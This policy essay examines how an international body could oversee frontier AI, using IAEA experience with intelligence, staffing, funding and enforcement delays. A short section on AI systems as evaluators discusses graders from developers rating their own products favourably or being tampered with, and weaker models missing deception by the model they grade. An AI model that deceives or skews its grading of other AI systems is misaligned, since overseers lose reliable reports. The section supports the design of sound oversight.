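The delay also made the inspectors more dependent on the states that had caused it, because intelligence made up a larger share of the evidence once the building was gone. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and Maslov and Ustinov complain that the agency's conclusions rested mostly on information from third parties. Russia's objection would have been harder to make if inspectors had inspected the building in August 2007.

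### Iran and the documents from secret sources

Iran admitted in 2003 that it had failed to declare some nuclear material and activities. The next year, Western intelligence obtained documents, later called the "alleged studies", that appeared to describe work on a nuclear weapon. Jenkins, who was British ambassador to the IAEA at the time, cites the journalist Gareth Porter's account of where the documents came from. According to a former German official, the source belonged to the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exile group hostile to the Iranian government.

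ElBaradei and some of his advisers doubted the documents at first. Later information seemed to support the documents, and in November 2011 they formed the core of an assessment by ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, which helped persuade EU governments to impose harsh sanctions. Iran never saw the full collection. Jenkins says the documents contain errors and anomalies that nobody has satisfactorily explained, and that several governments had a motive to fabricate evidence, though he concedes there is no proof that they did.

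Doubts about these papers do not show that Iran was innocent. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) thought there was already plenty of evidence that it had done weapons-related work since the late 1980s. But a state cannot point out what is wrong with a document it cannot see, so the agency lost a check that had helped in the Niger case.

#### The objection to "intelligence-driven" safeguards

The IAEA called its new approach "information-driven", but Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven" and asked how Moscow could be sure that bad information would not provide cover for American interference in countries friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that Western countries wanted to use the agency to enter the "national security domain" of developing states. *Communication dated 5 March 2014* (2014), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, made the legal argument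 that information from open sources did not entitle the agency to demand more access than Iran's safeguards agreement allowed.

In 2014, Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, proposed that if the secretariat used anything except the results of its own inspections, it should disclose the source and defend the information in an open debate, where the accused state could respond. Russia and Iran would benefit from a rule that keeps secret evidence out, and the United States accused Russia of trying to weaken the agency. The objection still has some force because the agency's members have very unequal means of spying on each other, so a small country can be the subject of an intelligence file but will rarely be able to supply one.

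Hibbs warned that careless vetting or handling of intelligence from member states would seriously damage the agency's technical and political credibility. In late 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran's programme leaked to the Associated Press what appeared to be an Iranian graph with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. Hibbs thought outsiders knew too little about the page to draw any conclusion from it. The leak showed how easily such material could become a political weapon. He also noted that governments often degrade photographs before sharing them, to conceal how good their cameras are, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate.

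#### Amano's reply and the Israeli archive

The dispute resumed in April 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of secret Iranian documents. Israel shared them with the IAEA, and in September Netanyahu complained at the UN that the agency had not asked Iran a single question about them. Amano replied on 2 October, in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, that the agency "does not take any information at face value". He said it reviewed everything rigorously, reached its own conclusions, sent inspectors only where they were needed and did not discuss such information in public.

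His reply describes the right procedure, and the Niger case suggests that the agency can follow it. But outsiders have to take the reply largely on trust, because the agency keeps the information and its reasoning confidential. Meanwhile, Israel kept control of the timing of its disclosures. According to VOA, its defence minister said that it would "expose additional facilities" when it chose.

In 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared places in Iran, without mentioning the Israeli archive. Iran said it had no duty to respond to papers based on the "fabricated information" of intelligence services. In June the Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to grant access, its first on safeguards by vote in almost ten years. Seven members abstained, and Russia and China voted against. The vote shows that checking the evidence privately did not convince two of the Board's most powerful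 members. Four years later Iran still attributed the dispute to Israeli allegations (IRNA, 2024).

### How far a tip should change the body's mind

An oversight body can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, to judge how much weight to give a member's report. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that a site is in breach. A member with a good intelligence service reports 80% of real breaches, but also wrongly reports about 10% of compliant sites.

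Out of 1,000 such sites, 100 would be in breach and 900 would be innocent. The member would report 80 of the guilty sites and 90 of the innocent ones, so only 80 of its 170 reports would be right. A report therefore raises the chance of a breach from 10% to 47%:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

That is less than an even chance, but easily enough to justify questions and probably a visit. If inspectors then find independent evidence, such as an unexplained power connection, that is five times as likely at a site in breach as at a compliant one, the odds rise from 80:90 to 400:90, or a chance of 82%.

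The member's silence can also be informative. It would stay silent about 20 of the 100 guilty sites and 810 of the 900 innocent ones, so if it reports nothing, the chance that a site is guilty falls to 20 in 830, or 2.4%. But this holds only if the member is even-handed. If it always protects the suspect, it would say nothing whether the site was guilty or not, and the chance stays at 10%. A body that wrongly assumed the member was even-handed would underestimate the chance of guilt about fourfold.

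| What the body learns | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The member reports a breach | 47% |
| The member reports a breach, and independent evidence supports it | 82% |
| A second member repeats the report from the same original source | 47% |
| The member reports a breach, but inspectors who would recognise half of all breaches find nothing | 31% |
| A hostile member, which accuses 40% of innocent sites, reports a breach | 18% |
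| An even-handed member reports nothing | 2.4% |
| A member that always shields the suspect reports nothing | 10% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for any intelligence service. The true rates also differ by target. The United States might be even-handed about a data centre in Brazil, hostile about one in China and protective about one in Texas. An oversight body should therefore keep a record of how each member's tips turned out, sorted by target.

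The row on repeated reports matters because governments share intelligence with each other. ElBaradei said that "a number of States" had provided documents about Niger. The documents were forged, and a body that treated each state as an independent source would have become more confident each time another state passed them on.

### The draft AI agreement's reliance on American and Chinese intelligence

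The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give this work to its Information Consolidation division, which would have no intelligence service of its own. They argue that giving an international body enough intelligence capability to reassure states would be unprecedented. They also think it unnecessary, because a secret superintelligence project would threaten everyone and states already have strong reasons to look for one.

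This argument gives good reason to expect states to collect intelligence, but much less reason to expect them to share it. Israel and the United States both wanted to know about the Syrian reactor, but neither told the inspectors in time. The draft requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to report and halt it. But a government can halt only a run that it controls, so it could argue that the duty doesn't cover runs its spies find abroad. The clause also doesn't cover a secret store of chips.

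The draft has one real advantage over the IAEA, which is that the division's two main suppliers of intelligence would be rivals who watch each other closely. The states that give the IAEA sensitive intelligence have mostly been the United States and its friends. If both of the division's suppliers had the record in the example above and independently accused a third country, the chance of a breach would rise to 88%. Parties would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and not to hide sites from them.

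Rivalry helps less when the suspect is American or Chinese. If an American company broke the limits, the division would learn nothing from the US government's silence and would have to rely on China. Because China would have reasons to accuse American companies falsely, the probability of a breach after a Chinese accusation might be only the 18% in the table. Independent evidence that was five times as likely to appear if there had been a breach as if there had not would raise this to only 53%. Worse, each government might know about a breach by the other and say nothing, because it has one of its own to hide or does not want the agreement to collapse.

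Intelligence would also flow out of the body, because the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This is meant to help the two governments check compliance for themselves, and they may refuse to join without it. But it reverses Blix's one-way rule. Inspectors visiting a data centre in India or France would be collecting information for two foreign intelligence services, as UNSCOM reportedly did for one in Iraq, but here the treaty would require it.

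The same clause would discourage other suppliers. Intelligence services normally share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission, a practice Scher and colleagues mention. If Japan told the division about a hidden Chinese data centre, the division would have to tell China, which might then identify the source. Japan would probably tell the United States instead, which would then decide whether to inform the body.

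Whistleblowers face a similar problem. The draft promises them anonymous channels and lets the body reveal their identity only when strictly necessary, but it does not explain how this fits with the duty to withhold nothing from the two governments. An engineer who reports an illegal American project needs to know that Washington won't learn who made the report. Negotiators could fix this fairly easily by exempting whistleblowers' identities and other states' intelligence from the duty to share, though both governments would lose some of the transparency they were promised.

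### Ways to make the body less dependent

More suppliers would help only if their information is independent. The body would need to know whether two tips come from the same agent or document, but governments dislike revealing this. They might tell two or three trusted staff members, much as Blix proposed in 1991. The body should also seek information from countries allied with neither the United States nor China, from victims of AI incidents, and from cloud companies and chip makers, which may know more about a hidden cluster than most governments do.

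The body's best investment is probably its own imagery and analysts. They would rarely discover a small hidden site, but they could help the body decide which tips to ignore. They would also supply the independent evidence that raises the estimated chance of a breach from 47% to 82%. The IAEA routinely uses commercial satellite images to plan inspections and check declarations. An AI body could also use the chip register, electricity data and a collection of genuine training records. It would still depend on governments for intercepted messages and human sources, which are often the only evidence of what is happening inside a building.

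A duty to disclose could fill the gap that the IAEA's Board left in 1992. Members would have to report credible evidence of a breach within, say, 30 days, though they could remove details that would expose a source. Nobody could reliably enforce this, because outsiders seldom know what a government knows. But when a member did come forward, the body could require it to state when it first learned of the breach, and could then publish the delay. That might embarrass a government that had withheld information for seven months, but it would have little effect on one that believed secrecy was protecting it from attack.

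Accused states should also have a right of reply. Under the draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Rauf and Kelley propose that the IAEA adopt the procedure used by the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban organisations, where the accuser presents its case to a council and the accused answers. This is much fairer than a secret file, but governments might stop supplying information if presenting it could expose a sensitive source.

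Asking a state for a reply also warns it if it is guilty. A company can delete training logs or copy a model to another site in minutes, whereas Syria could not move a reactor in five days. The draft lets officials watch a suspected site and search vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before inspectors must be let in, but this would not stop someone from sending a file over a network. An AI oversight body would have to require operators to store tamper-proof records elsewhere in advance, so that its questions did not give a cheat time to destroy the evidence.

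Russia's proposal goes too far in barring the secretariat from using a tip even to choose where to look unless it is ready to disclose the tip's origin. A better rule would let the body ask questions or inspect on the basis of secret intelligence, but not find a state in breach on evidence that the state had no chance to challenge. Rauf similarly says that intelligence can justify questions but that the agency needs additional evidence to go further. However, some guilty states would escape a formal finding under such a rule. The case against Syria might have failed, because Israel had destroyed the best evidence before any inspector could see it.

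## Staff, money and technical means

An oversight body needs people to investigate tips and computers to test what those people find. Governments have so far funded little of either. The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, some 80 times as much.

The British and American figures in the table are from 2026. The others are rounded, and some are a year or two older.

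| Body | Money per year | People | Computing and laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion |
| US CAISI | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan that ran to September 2026 | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff | Developers supply part of it |
| EU AI Office | A share of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 staff, including lawyers and economists | Contractors do some of the technical work |
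| UN scientific panel | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | 40 part-time experts and a small secretariat | None, since it reviews existing research |
| IAEA safeguards department | About €160 million, plus voluntary contributions | About 280 inspectors among several hundred staff | Its own laboratories for nuclear samples |
| OPCW | About €85 million | About 500 staff | Its own chemistry laboratory |

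The often-quoted figure of $15 million for CAISI combines two sources of money. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Congress provided $10 million for 2026, and a federal technology fund lent another $10 million over two years. The loan period ended in September, leaving the $10 million reported in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

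Both governments plan to spend more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the UK institute an extra £120 million but does not give the period. The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. Over the summer, a House bill proposed $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the office would eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By late November, the pending House legislation proposed $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported.

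IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic tests and standards and $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version with its own high-security computing. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. These estimates are for one country's testing office, which would not have to pay for foreign inspections.

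The difference in funding seems to affect results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is only modest evidence that it found less. It does employ some very strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

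### Recruiting against company salaries

The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395, which nearly doubles ordinary civil service pay. In its estimate for CAISI, IFP assumes a similar salary of about $195,000, or roughly $350,000 per technical post with pensions and other overheads.

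AI companies pay far more than the British and American offices do. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock compensation at about $1.5 million per employee. A secretariat within the UN system could not easily pay much more than those offices, because the UN pay scale is benchmarked to the US federal civil service. A body outside the UN system could set its own scale, but its member states would have to accept paying an inspector more than they pay their own ministers.

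Well-qualified people sometimes accept the pay cut. The UK institute's chief technology officer led governance work at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In return, they got early access to models and influence over government policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested recruiting experts for "tours of duty" lasting a few years rather than for their whole careers.

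Such people also need to believe the job will last, and those with offers from frontier companies have little reason to risk joining an unstable office. CAISI's director lost his post in April 2026 after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned within months. In November the office still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

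Because international inspectorates appoint staff for short periods, inspectors often leave once they know a country's facilities well. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and the IAEA generally does the same for professional staff. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, listed the rotation of inspectors among the agency's administrative problems. Turnover does bring in recent knowledge, which is especially valuable in AI. However, staff who expect to leave may avoid offending their next employer, which for an AI inspector could well be the company under inspection.

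### Nationality and security clearances

An international body needs staff from many countries, partly because members distrust an inspectorate full of their rivals' citizens. Under the IAEA Statute, competence comes first, but the agency must also consider geographical balance and members' contributions. AI expertise is much less evenly distributed than nuclear expertise. The body might struggle to fill some posts if it reserved them by nationality. Hiring only on experience would bring in many recruits from American companies.

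Security rules narrow the choice of staff further. The UK institute advertises its jobs to applicants of any nationality or background, but successful candidates need a government security clearance and should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The institute can rely on one government to vet everyone. In an international body, Chinese and American engineers could not get clearances from each other's governments, and neither government would accept the other's vetting. The body would probably have to divide sensitive work so that each person saw only a small part of it, which would make it harder for staff to connect findings.

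Members can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. The agency protested but could not send them. Frontier AI testers are scarcer than nuclear inspectors, and a host state that rejected ten of them might deprive an AI oversight body of most of its expertise in one kind of test. An AI treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may reject each year.

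### Experts on loan

A body that can't hire enough experts can borrow them. The IAEA calls some of its borrowed specialists "cost-free experts" because a member state pays them while they work for the secretariat. An AI body could borrow staff from national testing offices and start work years before it had trained its own. This is probably the best way to begin, but most of these offices have few people to spare. IFP considers loans from other agencies too piecemeal to staff even a minimal CAISI.

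Borrowing staff also favours rich members. In the 1990s wealthy countries lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than 100 officers free of charge. Developing countries objected that they could not afford to do the same and were losing influence, and in 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out most such loans. UNSCOM, which depended on lent experts in Iraq, had a more serious problem because those experts had divided loyalties. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff.

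Experts from companies have the most recent knowledge but also the clearest conflict of interest. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Its working groups of 15 to 20 people could each include up to three with ties to industry, at most a fifth of the group. That limit seems sensible for writing a scientific report but is too generous for an inspection, where a single OpenAI employee could learn a great deal about Anthropic's next model. Companies could still lend engineers to build testing software or train inspectors, as long as those engineers never saw a competitor's secrets.

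### What it costs to test an agent

Testing an AI agent can be expensive, while checking a model's answers to a thousand questions is cheap. An agent may spend hours or days on a single task, generating text and running programs the whole time, and testers need to repeat the task because the agent may succeed once and fail the next time.

Mythos completed the UK institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Testers would need about 320 attempts to measure a rate near 30% to within five percentage points. At a hypothetical $1,000 per attempt, one task would cost $320,000, and testing one model on 50 tasks would cost $16 million, more than CAISI's budget. Testers can accept less precision on most tasks, and with 30 attempts per task the same set would cost $1.5 million.

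Spending less per attempt can also produce misleading results. The UK institute warned in July that cheaper tests may understate the cyber risks of new models, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails after an hour may succeed if it can keep trying for a day, and a criminal group or a foreign government might well pay for the extra time.

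IFP's computing budget looks low in this light. It equals 8% of spending on staff and overheads, or about $6 million of the $84 million. This might be enough if developers let the office use their models for free, but they would then control how much testing it could do.

Money also can't shorten a task that takes several days. Testers can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, but if they have access for only a few days, they may have no time to correct a mistake and start again. They may also need human experts to attempt the same task, so they can tell whether the agent failed at something easy or nearly impossible.

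### Tests that new models outgrow

A test stops being useful when every new model passes it. The Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists this among the reasons there is still no settled science of frontier assessment. The simulated network attack is an example. No model had completed it before April 2026, so it could show how far each one got. Once models complete it regularly, it will show very little about how they differ.

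Replacing tests is expensive. IFP estimates that developing evaluations and standards costs $24.6 million a year, nearly twice the $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. It expects this cost to fall because it thinks most tests could last for many years and the staff could then move to other work. This seems optimistic for tests of agents. In its advertisement, the UK institute describes a team that continually builds more realistic simulated networks, and says that frontier models can now work independently for days with increasing reliability.

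The best tests are kept secret because developers can train a model on a test they have seen, deliberately or by accident. But members of an international body will want to examine a test before they accept its results for one of their companies. The body could publish old tests and keep the current ones secret, which would at least let members judge the quality of its work a year later.

### How many inspectors a permanent presence needs

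Suppose the body keeps two inspectors on duty at all hours at each of 50 large data centres. Two is the minimum if an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve training runs on site, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The calculation is short:

- 50 sites with two inspectors each make 100 posts.
- Each post covers 168 hours a week, so the total is 16,800 hours.
- At 35 working hours each, this takes 480 inspectors.

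The figure of 480 inspectors makes no allowance for absence. If leave, illness and training take up ten weeks a year, the body needs 480 × 52/42, or about 594 inspectors. At IFP's $350,000 per technical post, they would cost about $208 million a year. A testing team as expensive as the UK institute would bring the total to roughly $300 million, excluding secure computing and housing abroad.

The IAEA has fewer than half as many inspectors as the AI body would need, and they cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. They spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, including travel, while the AI body would need about 109,000 eight-hour shifts a year, nearly eight times as many. The IAEA can manage with so few inspectors because uranium in a sealed container stays there between visits, and a broken seal shows if someone has opened it. But a data centre can switch from permitted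 work to a banned training run within minutes, without anyone moving a chip.

Monthly visits would be much cheaper. If four inspectors spent five days a month at each site, they would use 12,000 inspector-days a year. The body would need 120 inspectors if each spent 100 days a year in the field. But each site would have no inspectors about five-sixths of the time, and 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Monthly visits would therefore be safe only if tamper-proof records or monitoring devices covered the days between them. Reliable devices would save the body perhaps more than $100 million a year in salaries.

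### How contributors gain influence

International organisations get most of their money from assessed contributions, which are compulsory and follow a formula based mainly on national income, and from voluntary contributions. Donors can earmark voluntary contributions for a particular purpose, which gives them influence without a vote. For example, a government could pay for extra inspections of its rival's data centres but not of its own, and the secretariat would find it hard to refuse the money.

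The IAEA has long depended on voluntary contributions for new tasks, because its members have mostly held growth in the regular budget close to zero after inflation. These contributions paid for much of the extra work when the agency began monitoring the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The inspections were valuable, but they relied on donors with a strong interest in one country. Rockwood and colleagues list chronic underfunding among the agency's problems.

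Assessed contributions are safer in principle, but members can pay them late. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and China for about 20%. If the AI body used the same shares for its $300 million budget, all the other members together would provide $174 million, enough to run it for just under seven months. Either country could withhold payment to punish the body for an unwelcome inspection without saying that was the reason. Under the UN Charter, a member normally loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes two full years of contributions.

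At the end of 2025, members owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.6 billion or so, most of it due from the United States. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. He also complained about a rule that makes the UN credit unspent money back to its members, even when it was unspent because they had never paid it. The General Assembly had by then cut the 2026 regular budget to about $3.45 billion, 7% less than the year before. The UN was still operating that autumn, but its AI panel relies on an organisation that is cutting posts.

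The IAEA depends on the same contributors, since the United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for a scientific panel on AI, but not the IAEA. The administration may value inspections of other countries more than scientific advice it dislikes. It would probably be less tolerant of an AI body that inspected American companies.

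A cash reserve of $126 million would let the body in the example operate for a full year without American or Chinese contributions. It should also be allowed to keep unspent money. Both measures would make a payment delay of a few months much less useful as a threat, though neither would protect the body if a member stopped paying permanently.

### Sharing institutes and computers

National testing offices could pool their work instead of waiting for a new secretariat. Britain could lead on testing for cyberattack risks, for example, while Singapore tested models in Asian languages, so neither would have to pay for a full set of specialists. Pooling would also save time, because the offices already have staff, software and some experience of joint tests. But the pool would depend heavily on Britain, and a government could still order its own office to withhold results. Transformer reports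 that the US administration did this with CAISI's results in June 2026.

A body also needs reliable access to computing power. The UK institute's priority access to public supercomputers is a good model, because no developer can withdraw it after a critical finding. Members could promise an international body a fixed share of their own public machines, preferably in several countries. These machines can only run models whose weights the body has, so testers of closed models will usually still have to use the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to see the test questions.

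Gifts from companies are tempting when public money is short. The UK government offered researchers up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon's cloud business through its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under control. A new British laboratory for detecting biological threats will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. HM Treasury presents the credits as a vote of confidence. This arrangement is reasonable because the laboratory will study pathogens, not judge those companies' models. But an inspectorate that took two-thirds of its resources from the companies it inspected would have very little independence.

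### Making the companies pay

A compulsory levy could use the companies' money without letting them choose how it is spent. Supporters can point to American nuclear plants, whose fees cover most of their regulator's budget. UNMOVIC was funded from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, so Iraq paid for its own inspections and could not stop them by refusing to pay. A $300 million levy on AI developers would equal about 4% of what OpenAI alone spent on computing in 2024, and would be a minor expense if divided among all the frontier developers.

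*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) warns that private auditors could become rubber stamps if the laboratories they audit pay them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated. It was responding to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. Public representatives hold a majority on FINRA's board, but critics worry that they may gradually develop conflicts of interest themselves.

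The Council would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funds would pay for defining what "safe" means. This is a good rule for an international body too. The levy should follow a fixed formula, such as a share of computing expenditure, and go into a common fund so that no company pays its own examiner. A levy based on computing expenditure would give companies a reason to understate it, but the body would want to check those figures anyway.

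A levy does not remove the host state's influence, because the American government would have to collect the money from American companies and pass it on. Congress could stop the payments as easily as it can withhold a contribution. The treaty could let the companies pay the body directly, but American law would still have to require them to pay.

### AI systems as evaluators

The most obvious way for a small staff to do more is to use AI. IFP notes that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. An AI system can read those pages in minutes, write new test questions, attack a model's safeguards in thousands of ways and compare a company's training records. Without AI, a team of 100 people could examine only a tiny part of what 50 data centres produce.

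The best AI systems for this work come from the companies under review. A model might rate its developer's products too favorably, either because training led it to prefer answers like its own or because the developer had tampered with it. The developer could also withdraw access during a dispute, or read inspectors' queries to learn what they were looking for. Rost describes the extreme case, in which the system that needs governing "sits inside the governance process".

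Inspectors could use a competitor's model as the grader, but this is only a partial solution. Suppose two graders from different companies each miss 20% of dangerous transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they were trained on similar data and make the same mistakes, both could miss the same 20%, and the second grader would catch nothing more and would give inspectors false confidence. A competitor's model may also grade too harshly.

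Open-weight models avoid some of these problems, because an oversight body can run them on its own machines, where no company can see the questions or switch the model off. They are usually less capable than the best closed models, so they may miss subtle deception by the model they are grading. This may not matter much for routine work such as sorting transcripts.

Whichever model it used, the body could measure the grader's mistakes by mixing in transcripts that human experts had already marked as dangerous. If the grader missed 15 of 100, it would be unsafe to rely on alone. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. At ten minutes each, 1,000 transcripts would take one person nearly five working weeks, and even CAISI has enough staff for that. The method works only while human experts can recognise a dangerous transcript, so the body would still have to hire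 some of the experts the companies pay so well.

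## From a finding to action

An oversight body with the staff to recognise a breach still has to get someone to stop it. The case must pass through an alert, an assessment, a reply from the accused, a finding and a decision by the members before anyone imposes a penalty, and someone can delay it at every step.

### Who can delay a case

The table applies these steps to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which gives an accused state very little time.

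| Step | Who can delay it | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The developer, its host state, or a member that keeps its intelligence to itself | None |
| Assessment by the secretariat | The secretariat, or anyone who holds the records it needs | None |
| Reply | The accused state | 36 hours to acknowledge the concern, five days to explain |
| Challenge inspection | Any member of the Executive Council, then the accused state | 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has approved |
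| Finding | Any member of the council | None |
| Penalty | Any member of the council, and every state that has to carry it out | None for the council's decision |

The deadlines apply only to the accused state, so the council can take as long as it likes. If the accused state used all five days and the council then acted at once, inspectors could enter the site on the sixth day. But the council needs consensus both to send inspectors and to find a violation, so an accused council member could stall its own case at both steps.

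The draft also requires both the accused state and its accuser to approve the inspection team. The technical body would keep lists of the inspectors each state accepts, to prevent disputes at the time of an inspection, but a state could accept only a few. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit, and 20 is low for a country with as many data centres as the United States.

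### Iran's first case, 2002 to 2006

The IAEA has now taken Iran through most of these steps twice, which gives real dates to compare with the draft's deadlines.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | August 2002: an exile group reveals hidden sites | From 2019: Iran fails to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites |
| Secretariat reports breaches | November 2003 | Several reports, the last in May 2025 |
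| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 (22 for, 1 against, 12 abstentions) | 12 June 2025 (19 for, 3 against, 11 abstentions) |
| Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 (27 for, 3 against, 5 abstentions) | 9 September 2026 (23 for, 3 against, 8 abstentions) |
| Security Council responds | First sanctions in December 2006 | No new sanctions so far |

The first case, Iran, took about 42 months to reach the Security Council, and the longest wait came after the secretariat had established the main facts. The IAEA Board's finding, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), rests on breaches the Director General had described 22 months earlier.

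The Board had the evidence and was allowing time for diplomacy. In November 2004 Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. The talks made little progress, according to Security Council Report's *February 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006), and in August 2005 Iran reopened its nuclear plant at Isfahan. The Board made its finding a month later.

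Kerr explains in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that the IAEA Statute then required the Board to notify the Security Council, but the Board didn't say when it would do so. The United States later acknowledged in its *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) that members had put off the report in September and again in November to give Iran another chance. Russia and China had abstained in September but voted for the report in February, after the other powers agreed that the Security Council would wait until March before acting.

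This patience won over two states that could have vetoed sanctions, and Iran made little technical progress in the meantime because it had stopped enriching for about 14 of the 42 months. A week after the February vote, Iran was feeding uranium into a single centrifuge, and soon afterwards into ten, while a large plant needs thousands. An AI body could copy the useful part of this arrangement by allowing time for talks only while the developer keeps the disputed training run suspended.

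### Iran since June 2025

The second finding concerned much older activities. In its resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board noted that three undeclared sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate with the investigation since 2019. It also reused, almost word for word, the 2005 sentence that put off the report to the Security Council. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

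Tehran called the resolution political and said it had ordered a new enrichment plant, Iran International reported. It declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA the same day, and inspectors were due there the next morning, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The inspectors never went, because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June and the United States joined in. The attacks lasted until 24 June, according to the IAEA (2025).

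The finding probably didn't cause the strikes, since an operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. But Israel did not wait for the Security Council to respond to the finding, just as it had not waited for inspectors in Syria in 2007.

The formal process continued after the bombing. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then agreed with it on a way to resume inspections at the damaged sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled this agreement after the Board passed another critical resolution in November 2025. In June 2026, during a second war that had begun in February, the Board expressed regret in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) that Iran had remedied nothing in 12 months, but it still did not report Iran to the Security Council.

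It did so in September, 15 months after the finding. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* expected no concrete action, because Russia and China can veto it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

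By mid-November, IAEA inspectors had not seen Iran's bombed nuclear sites for more than 16 months. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes periodic visits to undamaged sites, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) mentions only one visit since the 2025 strikes, to the Bushehr power station in September. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency told members on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use.

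Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he added that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* quotes his complaint that Iran's enemies had attacked its facilities, disrupted inspections, and used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution.

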